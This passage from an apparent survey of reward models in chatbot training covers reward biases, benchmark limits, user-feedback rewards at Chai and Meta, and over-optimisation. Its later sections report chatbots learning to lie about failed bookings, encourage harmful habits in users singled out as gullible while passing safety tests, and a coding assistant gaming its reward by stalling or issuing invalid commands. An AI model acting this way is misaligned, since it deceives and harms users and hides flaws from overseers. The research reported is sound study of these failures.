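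The raters aren't the users. According to Lambert, professional workforces following long instructions now supply the data for the most popular chatbots. Lambert and Calandra (2023) observe in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the resulting comparison pairs form a closed collection that doesn't represent the people who later use the chatbot. A rater may be reading the answer to someone else's question and never has to act on the advice.

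### Length, lists and a confident tone

Good answers are often long and often contain lists and technical terms, so a reward model can learn to reward these features instead of quality. To measure how much each feature affects the score, researchers need pairs of replies that differ only in that feature.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of replies with and without each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result without it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both replies in a pair, any quirks it introduced were in both. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data scored it.

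The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. The rate was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and for vagueness, but only 12.6% for lists. The models scored the list higher in 89.5% of cases, but people preferred the list about as often, so a strong preference for formatting is not by itself an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one reply in a pair used a list, the labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Training had apparently amplified a mild preference in the data.

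More recent reward models can have the opposite fault, a bias against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be padded and still be correct. Each question came with a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

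Tone had a more uniform effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer carried this preface and the wrong one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without it higher, even though an admission of doubt is more useful to the user in that case. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier shown that reward models favour replies that come with a high confidence rating. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier results in which plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones and hedged statements received negative rewards. InstructGPT tended to hedge instead after its labellers were told to reward humility, so whether training favours confidence or hedging seems to depend on the instructions and the data.

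### Corrections, and where the pressure goes

The simplest correction is to add data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary training pairs, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to include the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further on the results. The models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the models had not been overrating.

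Fein and colleagues modified the reward model after training. They calculated the difference between its average internal activations on padded answers and on concise ones, called this the "length direction", and removed the part of each activation that lay along it. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy hardly changed (from 70.1% to 69.3%). The same technique reduced the penalty on hedging, but it could not remove the reward for agreeing with a user's mistake without also weakening the reward for agreeing with users who were right.

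A third option is to leave the reward model unchanged and subtract points for length while training the policy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, did this in its final run, with a Skywork reward model. Lamparth and colleagues tested the other effects of such a penalty by training a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against another Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

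| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the chatbot's replies, as intended. The chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered trivia questions less accurately, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that the penalty discouraged hedges, which add length and which the reward model already scored low.

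Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they show why the usual checks miss it. One published correction fits a curve to the relation between score and length over a whole set of replies, then subtracts it. This cut the average correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But only differences within a prompt affect the policy, and within prompts the correction left the four newer reward models in the test favouring shorter replies. In three of them, this preference was stronger than their length preference in either direction before the correction. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. To tell the two apart, the tester has to optimise something against the corrected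 reward and measure several traits of the output. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

### Objective mismatch

That result is a special case of a broader problem that Lambert and Calandra call "objective mismatch". They borrowed the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to predict its surroundings and then uses the predictions to choose its actions. In such a system, the most accurate predictor may not lead to the best actions.

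Lambert and Calandra argue that chatbot training relies on three measures that do not necessarily improve together. Developers fit the reward model to agree with labels, train the policy to raise the reward, and judge the finished chatbot by other means, such as benchmark tests or users' preferences. Yet they take a rising reward as a sign that the chatbot is improving, and good agreement with labels (60–75% on held-out pairs, in practice) as a sign that the reward is fit to optimise. Lambert and Calandra attribute the needless refusals, wordiness and hedging of early chatbots to this mismatch.

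Held-out accuracy measures how often the reward model correctly ranks a fixed set of pairs, with every pair weighted equally. It can miss errors on the new replies the policy writes, and training moves the policy towards whichever of those replies the reward model overrates. In a small example from *Rufus-Air*, the reward model could not consistently score the policy's own replies to HelpSteer3 prompts, even though HelpSteer3 had shown the widest gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies among the datasets compared, and the final run used prompts from another dataset.

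*The Alignment Ceiling* was a position paper with no experiments. Others have since taken reward models with known benchmark scores and tested what each one produces.

### What benchmark scores predict

The early results were mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models on RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark, higher scores correlated with worse chatbots after training. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a narrower, positive link: reward models that were better at ignoring style produced policies with less style bias.

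RewardBench 2, which Lambert helped make, was meant to be a better predictor. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, safety and mathematics. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing scores about 25%. Malik and colleagues then used reward models in two ways.

The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot drafts N replies and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Across 113 reward models, with 16 drafts per prompt, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on other tests.

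The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, using 17 reward models and an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The benchmark identified poor reward models but could not rank the decent ones, since those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of about the same quality. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Fein and colleagues found that reward models have a weak tendency to favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models, which may contribute to this effect.

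Predicting how well a reward model will work in training is even harder when users want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for the two alternatives tested.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of reward models with equal scores producing chatbots of unequal quality. They used two generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing a reply, to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B.

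| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Quality of the policy during training | collapsed | kept improving |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The paper gives an invented example of unsound reasons, in which a user's presentation has gone terribly and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but picks it because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can earn reward just by using bullet points. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs where the reward model made the right choice and had sound reasons correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. Those higher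 correlations come from a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers trained to have sound reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. The table's figures for unsound reasons also depend on Gemini's judgment, but the near-equal accuracies and the opposite results of training do not.

### Accurate scores that teach little

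A reward model can rank every reply correctly and still barely change the chatbot if its scores are too close together. Suppose it scores four replies 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the order the developer would rank them. Its accuracy is 100%, but at β = 0.5 the ideal policy raises the odds of the best reply over the worst by a factor of only exp(0.06), or about 1.06.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that small differences in score also slow training. The algorithm makes replies with above-average scores more probable and the others less so, and if all the likely replies score about the same, it barely changes their probabilities. The effect depends on the variance of the scores across the policy's own replies to a prompt. The minimum training time for a given improvement scales as this variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance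 to an eighth doubles the minimum.

To test this, the researchers treated one strong reward model as the true reward and trained others to imitate it. They varied the share of training pairs drawn from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but moved its scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

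| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked replies perfectly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward did better than the true one. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The negative sign is partly due to the artificial entry in the last row. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of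 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because under the learned rewards true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall.

These results help explain the split in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. The results also complicate Lambert and Calandra's warning that a reward model from which a policy easily earns high reward is not necessarily a good one, because a reward that is too hard to increase is no use either. Razin and colleagues' second experiment supports the warning itself. Of four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in reward, but not the largest rise in true quality.

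The best of the four also differed from one starting policy to another, so no single ranking can identify the right reward model for every developer. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to build one from their own chatbot, rather than download the top-ranked one.

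## Rewards taken from live users

Chatbot users give unpaid feedback when they tap a thumbs-up, ask for a different reply, complain, or close the app. These signals come from the person who asked the question and will act on the answer, so several companies have trained reward models to predict what users will do.

### Why developers want live signals

Companies train on users' reactions to the current version partly because, unlike paid comparisons, these arrive every day for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that training on satisfaction or engagement suits a company's commercial interests and could adapt replies to each user's tastes. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the rewards for a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

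There is also an argument from principle. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 Meta report by Han, Chen and colleagues, argues that a chatbot should satisfy its users, whose goals and values often differ from those of annotators following researchers' guidelines.

The signals contain useful information. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and trained a reward model on them without any preference pairs. The model matched or beat conventional reward models, and improved with feedback from more users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found mixed results when it tested whether a model improves by learning what a user's follow-up message asked for, as well as whether the user was pleased. The model improved on a benchmark of short questions,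 but not on one with longer and more complex requests.

Newer methods try to learn from users' follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that needs no reward model. If a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the method learns almost nothing from the second message because it has no bearing on the email. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from combining such feedback with a user's conversation history, though it used a fixed set of conversations, not a live product. The best-documented live deployments, at Chai Research and Meta, used much simpler signals.

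### Chai Research: replies that keep people chatting

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make the conversations more engaging and bring more people back. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

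The company had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Nobody judged the replies. The researchers took a label from what the user did next, and called it a pseudo-label:

- "conversation continues": the reply counts as good if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages (two worked better than one, and higher numbers brought no further gain)
- "reply not regenerated": the reply counts as good if the user did not press the button that asks for another version

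The two labels can conflict. If the user accepts a warm goodnight and then puts the phone down, the reply is good by the second label and bad by the first.

A small reward model built from GPT-2 learned to predict the label. The app then used it to pick the highest-scoring of four drafts for each message (best-of-N). This did not retrain the chatbot, which limited how far the reward could change its behaviour. If the chatbot writes a certain reply once in a hundred attempts, that reply appears among four drafts about 4% of the time, so no reward model can select it more often than that.

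Even so, with 12 million training examples, a reward model trained on the "continues" label lengthened the average conversation by 51% compared with no reward model, and one trained on the "not regenerated" label lengthened it by 21%. Using ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the increase, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. Conversation length also depended on factors other than what the chatbot wrote. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

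Irvine and colleagues then ran a 30-day test in which separate groups of new users got a chatbot with no reward model, or with one trained on either label or on both. Retention here means the share of users who were chatting on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. All figures are changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Retention at day 30 |
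|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| the user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| both happen | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The label that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest gain in retention. A team that chose its reward by conversation length, which takes hours to measure, would have missed more than half of the available gain in retention, which takes a month to measure. If the margins are standard errors, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The combined label's lead over "not regenerated" is within the noise.

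It is less clear why the ranking reversed. All three reward models cut the rate of regenerated replies by about the same amount, so the reversal does not seem to come from the "not regenerated" label removing more bad replies. Perhaps the "continues" label also favours replies that keep people typing without pleasing them, such as a cliffhanger or a misunderstanding that the user has to correct, but Irvine and colleagues did not test this.

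Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars, or at least three, lengthened conversations by about 9%. One that predicted whether it would get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size. They concluded that a reward model helps more by filtering out poor replies than by picking out excellent ones.

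The researchers calculated average conversation length using only conversations of up to 100 messages. A few conversations on the app were far longer (1.2% ran past 500 messages and 0.1% past 5,000), and including them would have made the average unstable. The cutoff is statistically sound, but it leaves out the conversations of the heaviest users, for whom it matters most whether more chatting is a benefit.

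### Meta: predicting a heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues chose this signal because its meaning is clear, there are enough hearts at Meta's scale, and people who give them tend to come back. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

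The reward model was built on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It was trained on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, and the researchers selected the examples so that 10% had received a heart. Because users give hearts to single replies in unrelated conversations, there were no pairs to compare, so the model learned to estimate the probability that a given reply would receive one. When Han and colleagues split a public set of preference pairs into single labelled replies, a reward model trained on those replies ranked replies only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the pairs.

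To check the reward model against real behaviour, Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for Love reactions, answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions it had produced in a live test. They suggest using the score to screen new versions before release, alongside other checks. The correlation is strong evidence that the score is accurate for chatbots not trained directly for Love reactions, but it doesn't guarantee that the score stays accurate once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

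They next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot against a weighted mix of rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the Love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
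| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The increase is statistically solid, but it comes from the tiny minority of replies that anyone reacts to. It is also weak evidence about retention, which the A/B test did not report. The retention analysis uses a unit of ten percentage points, which is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. Even if hearts caused people to return, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would improve the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Hearts may not have that effect, since people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to tap the heart and to come back.

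Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but the zero point of such a score is arbitrary, so the differences mean more than the percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a drop of 0.07 corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 to about 56%. The loss at the higher weight is therefore noticeable but moderate. It is also measured by the annotators' standards, which Han and colleagues doubt.

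Safety suffered because the reward model scored refusals low. It did so because people seldom give hearts to a refusal, even a justified one. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the reward model's training data, but this helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Violations still rose by more than a percentage point at both weights.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

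The chatbot changed mainly in tone. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also began ending conversations. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest Love weight said goodbye each time, once wishing the user a fantastic rest of the day. In another sample, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

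Han and colleagues traced the increase in farewells to the training data. People often end a pleasant conversation by giving a heart, when the chatbot is saying goodbye too. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Users were responding to the whole conversation, but the heart labelled the last message, so the reward model learned to associate hearts with farewells. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, whether or not the conversation had been pleasant.

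Chai's "continues" label has the opposite bias, rewarding replies that prolong a conversation rather than end it. A farewell counts as a failure because the user stops writing, and the label would favour the follow-up questions that Meta's chatbot dropped. Both companies chose their signals as signs that users were satisfied.

Lowering the weight reduced the problem at Meta. The version with a weight of 0.1 said "bye" more often than the baseline, but did not repeat it turn after turn. Han and colleagues also propose, but did not test, counting the Love score only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye could earn reward when the user is leaving but not in reply to a greeting. This would not fix the reward model's difficulty in telling true answers from false ones, and they considered the model useful only for tone and style. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*,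 found user signals for Meta's social chat characters so noisy that they kept only two, thumbs-up and whether the user continues, and used those only to select training examples.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Users can see when a chatbot says an unwanted goodbye, which is a nuisance. Williams and colleagues investigated a worse possibility, that some people give a thumbs-up to replies that harm them. They simulated the users because testing this on real people would have been unethical and expensive.

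Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations of four kinds, and the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, responded to them. Another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the responses from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-up and less likely to give replies like those with a thumbs-down. The cycle then repeated with the updated chatbot.

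| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for carrying on | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket through a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Asking whether to try something risky | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
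| Asking a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot had already had safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, except when giving advice on risky activities. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. Training also increased it in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harm. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for the therapy-like conversations, because many people would rather hear a hard truth, so they repeated the training with a mixture of users. Some had background notes suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the chatbot learned to encourage their bad habits while giving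 the other 98% sound advice.

Even a small group of gullible users is enough to make targeting them the most rewarded policy. Suppose 2 users in 100 are gullible, and encouraging a bad habit gains 3 points of approval from each of them but loses 5 from anyone else. Encouraging all 100 users gains 6 points and loses 490, while encouraging only the gullible two gains 6 and loses nothing. The selective policy therefore earns the most reward if the conversation contains any clue to which users are gullible.

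The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, users differed only in their favourite colour, and those who liked red rewarded harm while those who liked blue did not. The chatbot learned to tell them apart, and learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about character. In another variation, the openings were identical and the chatbot had to work out the type of user from the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and in 20% of those with users who did not.

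An online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of users who reward harmful replies matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. By the same reasoning, if only one in a thousand users rewarded harmful replies, a model with 100 million users would have 100,000 such users to learn from.

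The usual safeguards worked poorly. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like conversations. It did improve the test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence.

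Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the booking by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy-like task, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. Among the borderline replies that passed the filter, those that leaned towards encouragement earned higher ratings, and training pushed the chatbot further in that direction than any of the examples.

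These results show what training on such feedback can do, but they don't measure how often real users give it. The simulated ratings came from a language model instructed to react in certain ways, the booking tool never worked, and users who took a risk always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are artificial. The targeting result makes the experiment harder to dismiss, since it requires only that a small minority of users reward bad replies and that the chatbot can recognise those users. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have plenty of information they can use to do this. Paid annotators are better protected, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its replies.

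No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two models of about eight billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the model learned from the winning version. Harmful traits such as misrepresentation and disinformation became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and trait. After one form of this training, Qwen3-8B's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

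These results support the general claim that training on approval can reward deception, but El and Zou did not look for targeting. The pattern also wasn't uniform. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts, and in one sales run misrepresentation rose even though the pitches became no more persuasive, so winning approval can't be the whole explanation there. The audience was at least partly realistic, since real people who compared sales pitches chose the trained model's 56% of the time.

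### Whether users know best

The case for trusting users is strongest where they can see whether an answer worked. Cursor trains its programming assistant, Composer, on what programmers do with its suggestions, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in A/B tests programmers kept its edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. They chose live signals because users are much harder to simulate than computers. They also argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while people trying to finish their work notice when something is wrong.

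Composer learned to exploit the way Cursor turned behaviour into a reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Neither trick depended on fooling the programmers. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second by monitoring how often the model made edits, not through complaints.

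For many requests, users have much less evidence of whether a reply was good. A user whose booking has failed without their knowledge will thank the chatbot, and one who asks whether to stay in a relationship may not know for years whether the advice was good. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for well-being, argues that judgments made within a single session favour replies that soothe and agree, even when those replies leave the user worse off later.

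Measuring whether people return solves part of this problem, since the traveller with no ticket may well delete the app. But return visits have the same weakness as XiaoIce's turn count, because people also come back to things that do them no good. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, sent by either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who are already attached probably send more of them and also talk for longer. A reward model trained on whether users continue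 would learn the association anyway, as Meta's did with "bye".

A long conversation is also not necessarily an enjoyable one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines farewells designed to stop people leaving, such as a companion telling the user that it exists only for them. The researchers reasoned that such messages might keep people talking out of guilt, curiosity or anger as well as enjoyment. An angry user may send several more messages to complain, and Chai's "continues" label would count each one in the chatbot's favour.

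Some users notice these tactics. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) compared the questions at the end of every chat to social media techniques. Another had learned about manipulative goodbyes and gradually begun to leave the apps that use them. Retention would eventually reflect that departure, which is a reason to prefer retention to quicker signals.

Retention is hard to train on, though. Chai needed at least 10,000 new users in each group and a month to measure it, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term outcomes are difficult to predict from a single reply. Developers therefore train on a quicker proxy for retention, and treat retention itself as a proxy for benefit to users. Neither Chai's test nor Meta's measured whether users were better off.

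## What happens when the reward is pushed too hard

Every reward contains errors, whether it comes from a rubric, paid raters or users' heart reactions. Training reinforces high-scoring replies, including some that the reward overrates. Moderate training usually still improves a chatbot, but too much leads to over-optimisation, in which quality falls while the reward keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

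### Selecting for errors

Suppose a reward model's score equals a reply's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally from one draft to the next. A developer draws many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. That draft may be unusually good, or the reward model may have been unusually generous to it, and on average the two contribute equally. If it scores 3 points above the average draft, its expected quality is only 1.5 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normally distributed quality and error, with everything measured from the average:

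expected quality = score · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

Under this rule, the developer gets lower quality than the score indicates, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse than the rule assumes, for instance if they grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to prefer long answers. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the training pairs, and the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping. They think errors on unfamiliar replies cause most of the decline in quality.

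### The rise and fall, measured

To draw the whole curve, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of replies, and human judgments cost too much. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. This six-billion-parameter "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, 90,000 of which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model and measured how the gold score changed.

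They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With R for the gain in gold score, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the curves are

best-of-N: R = d · ( a − b · d )

reinforcement learning: R = d · ( a − b · log d )

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the errors reduce the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a / (2b), with a gain of a² / (4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a / b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

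Dividing each formula by its peak value removes a and b, so the following shares hold for any fitted curve.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-N | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Eight times | below zero | below zero |

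Both curves are flat near the top, so a developer who stops at half the ideal KL divergence loses less than a tenth of the peak gain.

For best-of-N, the distance depends only on the number of drafts:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

To derive this, we can rank everything the starting model might write by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be a reply's place in the ranking. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of N drafts falls at u with density N · u^(N−1), because any of the N drafts may be the best and the other N − 1 must rank below it. The logarithm of the ratio of this density to a single draft's is therefore log N + (N − 1) · log u. Under best-of-N, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula as long as no two replies tie.

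Four drafts, the number Chai used, give a divergence of only 0.64. Sixteen drafts give 1.84, a thousand give 5.91 and 60,000 give 10.0. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 drafts, and returns to its starting level at 25, which would take about 200 billion drafts. The computation needed to generate drafts keeps best-of-N from going far past its peak. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because each update starts from the last one, and in these experiments the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

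Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, so the fit at high N was a real prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which means their errors did less damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization against the reward model, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

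However, divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

The gold model is also only a stand-in. If raters choose answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their choices will favour those answers too, and the curve won't show the resulting loss. Lambert describes a related test with human labels, which Anthropic published in 2022. Researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a chatbot against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.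 This shows that over-optimisation also happens with human labels, though the test could not detect errors common to both halves.

### What later work has changed

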